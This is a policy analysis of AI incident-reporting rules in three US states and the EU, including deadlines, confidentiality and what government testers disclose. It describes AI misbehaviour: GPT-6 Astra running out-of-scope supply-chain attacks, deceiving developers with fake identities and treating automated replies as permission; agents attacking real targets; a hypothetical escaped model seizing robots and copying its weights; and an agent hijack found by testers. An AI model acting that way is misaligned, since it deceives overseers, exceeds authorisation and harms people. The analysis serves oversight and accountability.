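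All three states also require a faster notice in emergencies. A developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The laws mention law enforcement and public safety agencies, but which authority is appropriate depends on the incident. For example, if a model were interfering with hospital equipment, the police could do more that day than a financial regulator. The notice covers only future harm, so a death that has already occurred does not trigger it if nobody else is at risk.

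Infobae (2026) reports that, according to DIGIT's website, the 24-hour emergency notice does not replace the ordinary report in New York. The same reading makes sense in California, because a call to the police would not give the Office of Emergency Services the information its form requires. Both states' laws could be read otherwise, because they make the duty to file the ordinary report "subject to" the emergency rule.

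In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents. The agencies must review developers' reports but can decide whether to review reports from anyone else.

No state accepts a report to another state in place of its own, so a developer could have to report one incident to four offices, two of them in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Skadden, describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. All three laws would let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, once the state has designated that federal rule. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the developer would still have to send copies of its federal reports to DIGIT at the same time as it files them.

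### The EU's staged reports

The AI Act does not set a number of days for models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories specific deadlines for the initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
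- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

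A company has five times as long to report a death as a power failure. A plausible reason is that authorities can still limit the damage from a continuing outage or a stolen model, whereas after a death it may take time to find out whether the model was involved.

While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must update its report at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which means taking corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Because the 60 days start only at resolution, a signatory that needs a year to fix the problem has about 14 months to submit its final report.

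The states do not require a developer that learns more after its first report to follow up, though it "may file an amended report". This matters most in New York and Illinois, where shorter deadlines mean that developers know the least when they first report. These states may learn of an incident early but never find out what caused it.

### What the reports contain

The state reports are short. The EU's initial report has seven fields, and the final report adds two more. The table compares them.

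| Information | State report | EU initial report | EU final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Start and end dates | Start and end dates |
| Why the event qualifies | Yes | No separate field | No separate field |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Chain of events | Chain of events |
| Whether it involved internal use | Yes | No separate field | No separate field |
| Harm and victims | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
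| Which model was involved | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
| Material that sets out the model's role | No | Description | Description |
| What the company has done or plans to do | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it recommends that authorities do | No | Yes | Yes |
| Root cause | No | Not yet | Yes |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | No | Not yet | Yes |

The Act published by the Illinois General Assembly includes the question about internal use in its rules for the reporting form but not in its list of what a developer's report must contain. This will make little difference if the form has a box for it.

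The root cause analysis is the most useful part of the EU report for understanding a model. The signatory must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that preceded them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. If a model deleted a company's files, the analysis should show whether a user told it to, it misunderstood an instruction, or it deleted them to remove evidence of something else. In a state report, the developer could say only that the files were gone and that it had lost control of the model.

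Signatories must also record what they do not yet know and give a level of detail that suits the severity of the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make it easier for a company to report before its lawyers have determined who was at fault.

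### What starts the clock

If a deadline runs from when a company confirms an incident, the company can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. This can happen in good faith. Engineers may want to rule out a software fault, and lawyers may want to see the engineers' findings before agreeing that the event meets the legal definition.

California's law does not define "discovering". The 15 days might start when the developer learns of the event, or only when it concludes that the event was a critical safety incident. These dates could be weeks apart in a case of deception, because the developer must also decide whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

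The reasonable-belief test gives a company less control over when the reporting period starts, because the period begins once the developer has facts that would justify believing an incident occurred, even if a manager declines to draw that conclusion. Illinois uses this test alone. New York's wording is less clear, because it sets a deadline of 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from learning the relevant facts. The better reading is that the earlier deadline applies, since otherwise a company could ignore the reasonable-belief test until it reached a formal conclusion, but a developer could argue that it may choose the later one.

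New York's financial regulator already had a reporting deadline of the same length, but the period starts later. Financial companies must notify it within 72 hours of "determining" that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*. A bank that takes four days to confirm an attack can therefore report four days later than an AI developer with the same initial evidence.

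Even New York and Illinois require more certainty for the emergency notice than for the ordinary report. A developer must send the emergency notice within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent danger, whereas a reasonable belief can trigger the ordinary report. Read literally, these rules could make the emergency notice due after the ordinary report. A developer with good reason to think that people are in danger should not rely on this distinction to delay the notice.

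All three state laws also leave unclear whose knowledge counts as the developer's. In the Hugging Face case, one OpenAI team had seen warning signs weeks before the company linked its agents to the attack. If a similar case met the definition of a critical safety incident, the deadline could depend on whether that team's knowledge counted as the company's.

The main objections to an early trigger are that it produces false alarms and takes staff away from containing the problem. Someone can complete the short state form in an hour, so it should take little staff time. False alarms are a drawback, but a regulator can close a mistaken report more easily than it can make up for two weeks lost during a real incident.

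Reporting deadlines don't start if the developer never notices the incident. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report problems. The state laws leave how to detect incidents to each large developer's safety framework.

### A death suspected on 1 March 2027

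Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and takes over the robots in a warehouse, and one of the robots kills a worker. At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer has logs that support a reasonable belief that this is what happened. At 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March, it rules out a human intruder and confirms the cause. The developer has signed the EU Code, and all four sets of rules apply.

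The table gives the due dates for both possible starting points.

| Report | If the period starts on 1 March | If the period starts on 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency notice in each state, if others are in imminent danger | 2 March, 10 a.m. | 6 March, 10 a.m. |
| New York | 4 March, 10 a.m. | 8 March, 10 a.m., but only on the weaker reading |
| Illinois | 4 March, 10 a.m. | Does not apply |
| EU initial report | 11 March | 15 March |
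| California | 16 March | 20 March |

New York and Illinois should receive their reports by 4 March. The EU report is probably due on 11 March, because the developer already had good evidence on 1 March that its model was involved. In California, the developer could argue that its deadline is 20 March, although a cautious company would report by 16 March.

If the developer files its EU report on 11 March, the first update is due by 8 April and the next by 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, it no longer has to file the May update, and the final report is due by 29 June. The AI Office might therefore not receive a full root cause analysis until 120 days after the first suspicion.

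The EU deadlines would be earlier for other harms. If the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the five-day deadline would fall on 6 March. If it had also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of the local power supply, the first report would be due on 3 March.

A slower investigation would affect California's deadline most. If "discovering" meant confirming the cause, and the developer did not confirm it until 5 April, California's deadline would move to 20 April. The deadlines in New York and Illinois would still be 4 March. Of the 47 days between them, 12 would come from California's longer period and 35 from its later start.

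### Securities, data-breach and cybersecurity laws

The same event may fall under older laws that are not specific to AI. These laws are useful when a model causes a familiar kind of damage, such as a data breach, but they provide little information about why the model behaved as it did.

Under the four-business-day rule, a listed US company must disclose the nature, scope and timing of a material cybersecurity incident, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations, as Merken and Scarcella explain. If the developer in the warehouse example were listed and decided on 5 March that the escape was a material cybersecurity incident, it would have to disclose it by 11 March. This disclosure is public, unlike the state reports. But a large company would not have to tell investors about an alarming loss of control that cost it almost nothing. Even when an incident is material, the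 company does not have to describe the model's reasoning or earlier warning signs.

State data-breach laws differ in their deadlines and definitions, and some require notice to a regulator as well as to the people affected. If the warehouse model had copied employees' personal records, the employees might receive letters listing the data it had taken. These laws would not apply if the model had stopped the robots without accessing those records. Federal laws add similar duties for some healthcare and finance companies.

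A federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would also require companies to report a significant cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. This duty depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026, so a company has to check whether a final rule has taken effect and whether it covers its business. The reports would help the agency warn other operators about attacks. A model's deception of its own developer would not normally have to be reported unless it also damaged or compromised a computer system.

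In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The NIS2 Directive requires providers of important services such as energy, healthcare and cloud computing to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month after that notice. Financial companies must separately report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, as Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes.

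NIS2 comes closest to the Code's final report, because it also requires the type of threat or the root cause. But that cause might be a stolen password or an unpatched server, which would explain how the model gained access but not why it attempted to, whether it had done so before, or whether its developer could stop it from trying again.

These laws also often require the victim to report, but the victim usually lacks the developer's logs. Hugging Face, for example, could at first describe what happened on its own servers but not who was responsible. The developer may have no duty to report under a law about breaches of someone else's network. In New York, one department could receive both accounts. If an AI agent broke into a New York bank, the bank would report to the Department of Financial Services, and the developer would report to DIGIT, which is in the same department, if the event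 was also a critical safety incident.

A bill in Congress would instead require AI companies to report dangerous behavior itself, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella.

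## What developers and regulators may keep secret

In California, New York and Illinois, developers can black out parts of the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why. Regulators in these states can withhold an entire incident report without showing that anything in it is sensitive. The EU has no such blanket exemption, but the European Commission can refuse on several grounds to release what companies send it.

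### Redactions by the developer

Under SB 53, as passed by the California Legislature, a developer may redact a published document only where this is "necessary" for one of five purposes. The law gives no examples, but the purposes could cover redactions such as these:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets, such as an unpublished way of getting better results from a model in a test
- to protect its cybersecurity, such as the location of the servers that hold a model's weights
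- to protect public safety, such as the steps in making a pathogen that a model got right
- to protect US national security, such as a classified finding by a government tester
- to comply with another federal or state law, such as a privacy law

The New York clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), is almost identical, and so is the one in Illinois.

The word "necessary" should rule out redactions that only spare a company embarrassment. If a model broke into 12 practice networks, the developer might redact how it set up the test, but it would struggle to justify redacting the number of networks. However, the developer decides what is necessary, and no regulator has to approve its redactions before publication. None of the three laws defines a trade secret. An early New York State bill did, and one condition was that the owner had made reasonable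 efforts to keep the information secret.

The published version must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". For example, a developer might write that it removed two paragraphs on protecting model weights because they would help a thief. If naming the subject of the removed text would itself be dangerous, the developer can say less.

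This duty applies only to text that the developer wrote and then removed. A transparency report need only summarize the risk assessments, so a developer can often leave out a sensitive result from the start. Readers would then see no sign of the omission and get no explanation for it.

A developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. The laws don't specify when this period starts, but the date of publication is the natural choice. A company that publishes a redacted framework on 1 March 2027 could then delete the full text on 1 March 2032, even if it still sells the models the framework covers. New York's early bill would have made developers keep the full text for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward. If the company withdrew the model in March 2034, it would have had to keep the text until March 2039.

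That bill would also have let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read the full text on request, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The final text from the New York State Senate gives them no such right, and neither do the other two laws. An attorney general who suspects an improper redaction would have to use general powers of investigation or go to court. In Illinois, the outside auditor may see more than the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, but the Illinois General Assembly entitled the Attorney General only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

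Developers also worry that filing full reports with the state, even in confidence, could breach non-disclosure agreements. Martinez (2025) points out that SB 53 permits redactions only in published documents, while developers often use information licensed from other companies under such agreements. This conflict should be rare, because an incident report needs only a short statement and the developer writes its own summaries of internal use. The clause on published documents has a related gap, because it mentions only the developer's own trade secrets. To redact a partner's secrets, the developer would probably have to argue that another law forbids publishing them.

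### Records that regulators can withhold

The table shows which records each state exempts from its public-records law.

| Record held by a regulator | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Exempt | Exempt, but the clause cites the wrong section | Exempt |
| Report from an employee | Exempt | No provision | Exempt, but the clause cites the wrong section |
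| Unredacted audit report | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |
| Auditor's notes and working papers | No audit required | No audit required | Exempt |

Wrong citations in two of the exemptions could cause disputes. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts assessments of internal use submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made under Section 30 of its Act, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Someone seeking these records could argue that the exemptions, as written, don't cover them. A court would probably treat both citations as mistakes, since the cited sections don't provide for such assessments or reports.

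An exemption removes the public's right to demand a record, but it does not stop a developer from publishing its own copy. The exemptions cover only particular documents, so a journalist could still ask California's Office of Emergency Services for its emails with a developer, or for a list of the dates on which it received reports, although the office might refuse under a more general exemption. The special exemptions in New York and Illinois do not mention the registration statements that large developers file, so the lists of owners in those statements may be open to requests.

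California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on access to public records. The Legislature justified this exemption by saying that the records may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is a good reason for secrecy during an incident, but the exemption has no end date, so a report stays exempt after the danger has passed and the response is over.

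Employee reports need to stay confidential for longer, because publishing them could expose the person who wrote them. California's whistleblower chapter protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At some companies these staff may be a small team, so colleagues could recognise the writer from the details alone.

### Requests for documents in the European Union

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets and other business information, investigations and audits, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Article 55 extends this protection to the information that providers of models with systemic risk submit under that article, including incident reports.

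Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-records law, gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, including those written by companies. The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security or certain other public interests. It must also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If these exceptions cover only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

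Neither law takes priority over the other. In similar cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that institutions must apply each law in a way compatible with the other. Article 78 therefore supports the Commission when it relies on an exception, but does not make every document from a developer secret.

Suppose a journalist asks the Commission for OpenAI's report on the German website that its agents took over. The Commission could remove business secrets and details of security flaws, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the filing date or facts that newspapers have already published. If the AI Office were still investigating, the Commission might refuse to release any of the report. EU courts have accepted a general presumption that files on mergers and state aid are confidential, and the Commission could argue for the same treatment here. The journalist could cite a 2020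 judgment in which the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report, which, like a Model Report, contained a company's evidence about the safety of its product.

If the Commission refuses, the journalist could ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court. In a case about four trade documents, the Ombudsman found that EU institutions have wide discretion to protect international relations and the other public interests in the same clause, including public security. A refusal on security grounds would therefore be hard to overturn. But the Commission released large parts of the four documents after the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, so a complaint may be worth making.

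Even a provider accused of breaking the AI Act may be unable to see its whole case file. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs cases that could end in a fine, the provider receives the documents that the Commission cites against it, without other companies' business secrets. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, but they may not tell the provider what the confidential parts contain. States could use a similar arrangement to let independent researchers study incident reports that remain confidential, but none of the three state laws provides for this.

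### What the yearly reports can reveal

The public may learn about the confidential filings mainly from yearly reports by the regulators. The reports begin on 1 January 2027 in California and 1 January 2028 in New York, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029. The regulators must anonymise and aggregate information about incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An incident in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a report for almost two years.

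The Illinois Act only requires the agency to send the report to the General Assembly and the governor, although Morrison Foerster describes it as public. California and New York also name only officials and legislators as recipients, but the special exemptions do not cover the yearly reports, so people should be able to request them. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must also report each year on what employees have disclosed, again in anonymised and aggregated form.

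When only a few companies report, a regulator will find it hard to publish a total that is both informative and anonymous. Suppose five large developers operate in New York, and the report for 2027 lists one loss of control that caused an injury. With no other information, a reader has a one-in-five chance of guessing the company. If newspapers had already covered a robot that injured a warehouse worker, most readers could identify the company. New York's regulator could avoid this by leaving out the type of incident, but the report would then show only that one of the five companies had an incident.

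Health statistics raise the same problem. The US agency that runs Medicare does not publish counts of 1 to 10 patients, in case someone could identify them. A state that followed this rule would probably have to leave most of its AI incident figures blank. But a large company has a much weaker claim to privacy than a patient, so regulators have less reason to be this strict.

A total of zero would also be hard to interpret. California's officials decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, so their first report might list no incidents for 2026, even though AI agents broke into several organisations that year. Readers would not know whether developers had no critical safety incidents, failed to notice them, or read the definition narrowly.

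Regulators could make small totals more useful by adding figures that don't identify a company, such as the average time between discovery and report, and the number of reports from members of the public. They could also publish how many reports they rejected because the event did not qualify, and why, which would show developers how regulators interpret the definition. New York's and Illinois's reports, which are not limited to incident totals, could also describe the lessons of an incident without naming the developer.

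Independent databases are unlikely to fill the gap. The Responsible AI Collaborative and the OECD catalogue AI incidents, but the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, finds their systems limited in scope and reliability. They also depend largely on events that are already public, so a confidential report adds nothing to them.

### Does secrecy make companies more candid?

Supporters of secrecy argue that companies report more openly when their reports stay private. They also argue that published reports could help attackers and reveal trade secrets.

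The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It reports that its members' information-sharing agreement has already led to concrete safety improvements, but it does not describe them.

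The Forum's argument is about voluntary sharing, which it distinguishes from legally required reporting. A developer with a legal duty to report can't simply stay silent, but secrecy could still affect what it reports. The state definitions leave room to decide that an event does not qualify, and the developer chooses how much detail to give. If a report would become public and drive away customers, the developer would have a reason to read the definition narrowly and write as little as possible.

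Aviation provides the best-known evidence for confidential reporting. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot who has used NASA's reporting system recalls that it protected the pilot's identity and gave limited immunity for an unintentional violation if the report was filed promptly. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* explains that NASA also returns proof of filing. The pilot can use that proof to avoid a penalty if the regulator discovers the mistake another way.

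The state AI laws keep reports from the public, but they don't hide the company's identity from the authorities, including Illinois's Attorney General. California partly separates reporting from punishment, because its disaster agency receives the reports and only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Still, a company that fears punishment gets less reassurance from any of the three laws than a pilot gets from the aviation system.

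Aviation is also more open than this comparison suggests. NASA publishes many of the reports, without identifying details, in a searchable database. NASA's confidentiality is meant for mistakes and near misses. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, including the airline's name. The state AI laws, by contrast, require few reports of near misses and keep reports of deaths confidential.

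Data-breach registers provide evidence that publicity does not stop organisations from reporting incidents. Healthcare organisations in the United States must report any breach that affects 500 or more people to the Department of Health and Human Services, which publishes the organisation's name, the number of people affected and the type of breach on its website. The register contains thousands of entries, although it does not show how many breaches organisations hid.

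Publication does not guarantee accuracy either. After hackers attacked the payment company Change Healthcare in February 2024, the company's first public entry gave a placeholder figure of 500 people affected. The company later raised the figure to about 190 million. But the public could at least see the correction, which they could not have done if the report had been confidential.

A company usually has to write to the people whose data it has lost, so keeping a data breach off a public register would not hide it for long. But a developer may be the only one who knows that its model deceived it, so publicity could discourage it from reporting the deception. Injuries are harder to hide, so a sensible rule would name the developer when a model has injured someone, and allow anonymity or a delay when a model has deceived its developer without causing harm.

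### Attackers and rivals

A published report could help attackers if it described a flaw they could still exploit, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. The short state reports are unlikely to contain this much detail. The EU's final report is more sensitive because it must describe the inputs that led to the incident.

This danger usually falls once the developer has fixed the flaw. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts within seven weeks of the July attack, so they evidently thought they could explain what had happened without helping the next attacker too much. A law could make incident reports public after 90 days unless the regulator found a continuing danger.

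Secrecy can also leave other developers exposed, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may work against another's. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can warn each other, but in May 2026 the forum had only six members, and xAI and Mistral were not among them.

Trade secrets are a good reason to redact details such as how a developer trains or monitors its models. But competitors could not copy anything from the fact that a model injured someone on a certain date. Illinois already requires developers to publish audit reports with redactions, and the same method would work for incident reports. At present, developers must justify any redaction to their safety frameworks, but regulators can withhold an entire incident report solely because it is an incident report.

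States could also publish a short notice of each incident that caused an injury, listing the developer, the model, the date and type of incident, and whether the model was still in use. The public would learn much more from these notices than from a yearly total, and the notices would be of little help to attackers or competitors.

### Safe harbours for early reports

Regulators could also encourage candour by reducing the legal risk of reporting, and GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours for this purpose. An older paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposes safe harbours from liability for developers who hesitate to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

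The three state laws contain no such safe harbour. An incident does not in itself break these laws, but reporting one can reveal that the developer broke them in another way. Suppose a New York developer finds that a model has deceived its monitoring system, and that staff had skipped a check required by the company's safety framework. The incident report could give the state evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million. A safe harbour could waive that penalty if the company reported within 72 hours and fixed the problem, but keep it for companies that hid or lied about the incident.

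Waiving the penalty might not change much. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue, and lawsuits or lost customers could cost far more. Immunity from lawsuits would be a stronger incentive to report, but injured people would lose their compensation. A compromise would be to bar them from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from the company's logs. US aviation rules similarly let the regulator rely on evidence other than the pilot's report.

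The aviation system does not protect deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. If the state AI laws excluded accidents too, a safe harbour would cover little except cases where a model deceives its developer, because the other kinds of critical safety incident involve injury or catastrophic harm. A safe harbour would be more useful if states also required reports of serious near misses.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), mainly for AI security incidents. According to TinyFish, more than 120 organisations back it, and it would require participants to preserve nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, records of the tools an agent used and human approvals. This is far more than a state incident report contains. But joining a private exchange would not exempt a developer from a state's penalties. The Frontier Model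 Forum, an industry body, argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report. This protection would go too far if it let a developer discuss a serious incident with its competitors without telling the regulator.

A pilot of safe harbours would be hard to evaluate with so few developers, because one or two extra reports in a year could easily be due to chance. Regulators could learn more by checking whether companies reported incidents sooner after discovering them, and whether they included facts that the form did not require.

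## What public bodies must disclose about their own tests and use

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models, but no law requires either to publish its results. Public-records laws apply to both, but the exemptions are broad. Governments also keep records of their own use of AI. They publish some of these in inventories, and in 2025 the British government released a minister's ChatGPT conversations in response to a public-records request.

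### Access by agreement

AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government announced it would scrap the department and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. Neither body can order a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

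The same post describes a result of such an agreement. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later found two new security flaws in it. CAISI's staff combined these flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which let them control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The public learned this in September 2025, about two months after the work, from a post whose contents OpenAI chose.

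The British government decides case by case what to reveal about AISI's access to AI models. In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to a parliamentary question about whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release by saying that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, however, he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models AISI was testing, but did not name all the others (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

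Between these two statements, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access, the Financial Times reported in September. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI then confirmed in a letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

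AISI has published reports on only some of the models it has tested. By October 2025, it had tested more than 30, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025). AISI's own list of publications shows only two posts from before then that each cover tests of a single named model. Both are from late 2024, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on OpenAI's o1. The public knows more than these posts contain, because developers sometimes describe AISI's findings in their system cards. AISI also drew on its tests for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, but that report is little help to someone deciding whether to use a particular model.

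Both bodies can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. In July 2026, they jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

### What AISI published about Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared in April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

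AISI disclosed that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The report covers only cyber ability, although AISI also researches chemical and biological risks. It also leaves out the terms on which Anthropic provided the model and the transcripts readers would need to see why seven of the ten attempts failed.

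AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra that September was less favourable to the developer. In a simulation, AISI gave the model a security test and checked whether it attacked software outside the test's scope. It completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

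OpenAI had started releasing the model 25 days earlier. In its system card, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, because the tasks differed and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI also warned that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have expected AISI to find the opposite.

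A public tester that depends on voluntary access may be reluctant to criticize the company it tests. AISI needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the next model, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, but it published the finding anyway. Outsiders can't tell how often AISI has chosen not to publish a finding.

On 1 December, AISI published a technical report on a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI disclosed the median time and cost of a successful run, which were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also admitted that it had misconfigured a router, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The error let the models reach protected services without first breaking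 into the outer computers, which made the test easier than AISI had intended.

AISI has also disclosed an incident of its own. In August 2026, it reported that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and published a technical incident report. In October, it followed up with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that others rely on. The American state laws place their incident duties on frontier developers, so they don't require a government tester in the same position to report.

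### What a British records request could obtain

Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a British public authority normally has 20 working days to answer a request for recorded information. A requester who wants AISI's file on Mythos Preview would now write to the Cabinet Office. The Act contains exemptions for most of what the file is likely to hold:

- Section 23 covers information that comes from or relates to the security services, and section 24 covers other information where national security requires it.
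- Section 41 covers information that a company supplied in confidence, if releasing it would let the company sue.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests.
- Section 35 covers the making of government policy, and section 36 covers candid advice and discussion more generally.
- Section 22A covers continuing research that someone intends to publish, if early release would cause harm.

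Most of these exemptions require the authority to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy, but section 23 does not. This affects AISI because the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review Zero Energy's security design, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The centre's advice on the test is therefore exempt, however strong the public interest in disclosing it.

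Few requests have concerned AISI. In *Response: Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), DSIT answered questions about who would be invited to an AISI conference in San Francisco and how much public money would support it. It released part of the information within a week and disclosed more in *Response: Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), after a follow-up request. These replies show that the Act applies to AISI's records, but records about planning a conference are far less sensitive than records about testing a model's ability to attack networks.

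The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which hears complaints about refusals, does not appear to have ruled on a request for AISI's test results. Its decisions on DSIT suggest that a requester would struggle to get them. *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (ICO, 2025) concerned a request for information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. DSIT released some information and withheld the rest under sections 36 and 43, and the ICO upheld both exemptions. The ICO (2025) also upheld national-security redactions in a DSIT report on a different subject. But DSIT had withheld that entire report until the ICO began to investigate, so the complainant did get the rest of the text.

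AISI's own publications would help a requester. Since AISI has reported Mythos Preview's scores, it could not easily argue that the fact that it tested the model is secret. A narrow request, such as one for the number of steps completed in each of the ten attempts, would probably do better than a request for everything AISI holds.

### Exemption 4 and the American tester

In the United States, a requester would write to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The main obstacle is Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company.

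The Supreme Court widened this exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments. When companies were required to submit information, lower courts had generally protected it only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder for the government to obtain in future. The Court rejected the competitive-harm test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary.

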